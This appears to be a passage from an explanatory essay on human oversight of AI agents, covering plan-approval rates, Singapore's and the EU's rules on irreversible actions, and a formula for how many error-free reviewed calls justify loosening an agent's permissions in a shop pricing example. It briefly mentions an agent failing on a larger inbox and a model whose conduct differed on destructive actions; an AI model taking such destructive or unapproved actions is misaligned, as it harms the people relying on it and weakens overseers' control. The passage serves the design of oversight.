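People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they notice more dangers. Still, it suggests asking for approval once for the whole job, with the irreversible steps listed at the top. The harness then has to hold the agent to that plan and ask again if a recipient or amount changes.

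### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, includes reversibility among the factors for judging an agent's risk. It suggests human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. The framework is voluntary and lets firms decide which payments are small enough to go ahead without approval.

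The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output and stop it safely. Most agents that write code, edit budgets or set shop prices fall outside that class. Even where the article applies, a reversal may come too late for the person affected, as with the refused loan.

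### When to widen a permission

Firms will want to relax the rules as an agent builds a good record. To justify this, the record should cover the same kind of tool call in the same environment, with the same model, harness and instructions. OpenClaw worked well on Yue's test inbox but failed on a larger one because of the inbox's size.

The length of the record should depend on what a mistake costs. If a person has checked n calls in a row and found no error, the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Reviews stop paying for themselves when the error rate times the cost of a wrong call falls below the cost of a review. Putting the two together gives:

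error-free calls needed = 3 × average cost of a wrong call ÷ cost of one review

In the earlier example, a wrong live price costs $212 on average, counting both the mistakes that staff correct and those they miss. If each review costs $0.30, the shop would need 2,120 error-free price changes before dropping reviews, which takes 106 days at 20 changes a day. If the shop caps the loss at $50 by limiting the quantity on sale, a wrong price costs $32 on average, and the shop needs only 320 error-free changes, or 16 days. One error in the record raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7.

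The formula assumes that errors don't come in groups and that the manager actually reads each proposal. The shop can check the second assumption by planting wrong proposals. The formula also uses averages, so it doesn't help in judging a loss that could close the business.

An agent's coding record doesn't meet these conditions for commerce, even if the shop uses the same model. The record usually describes only the finished change, after the agent has run the tests and discarded its failed attempts. In a shop, customers would have seen those attempts. The record also reflects how quickly tests find a bug and how easily Git removes it, neither of which helps with a wrong price. GPT-6 Astra's results for destruction and transactions show that a model's conduct can also differ between kinds of action. A long coding record may be some evidence that the agent follows instructions, but the shop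 still has to measure how often its prices are wrong.

The shop agent can build its own record through staged proposals. When managers reject a price, they should enter the one they would have set, because an agent learns more from a mentor's answer than from a refusal. Once the record is long enough, the shop can let the agent make that kind of decision within a small budget instead of asking each time, then raise the budget in steps. After a serious error, the shop should tighten the permission again.

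A new model or a change in the agent's instructions should lead to a new trial, because the old record describes a different agent. The shop can shorten this trial by giving the new agent the old cases and comparing its proposed prices with those managers approved. The old cases won't cover newer products or market conditions, so the new agent should start with a small budget even if it does well.
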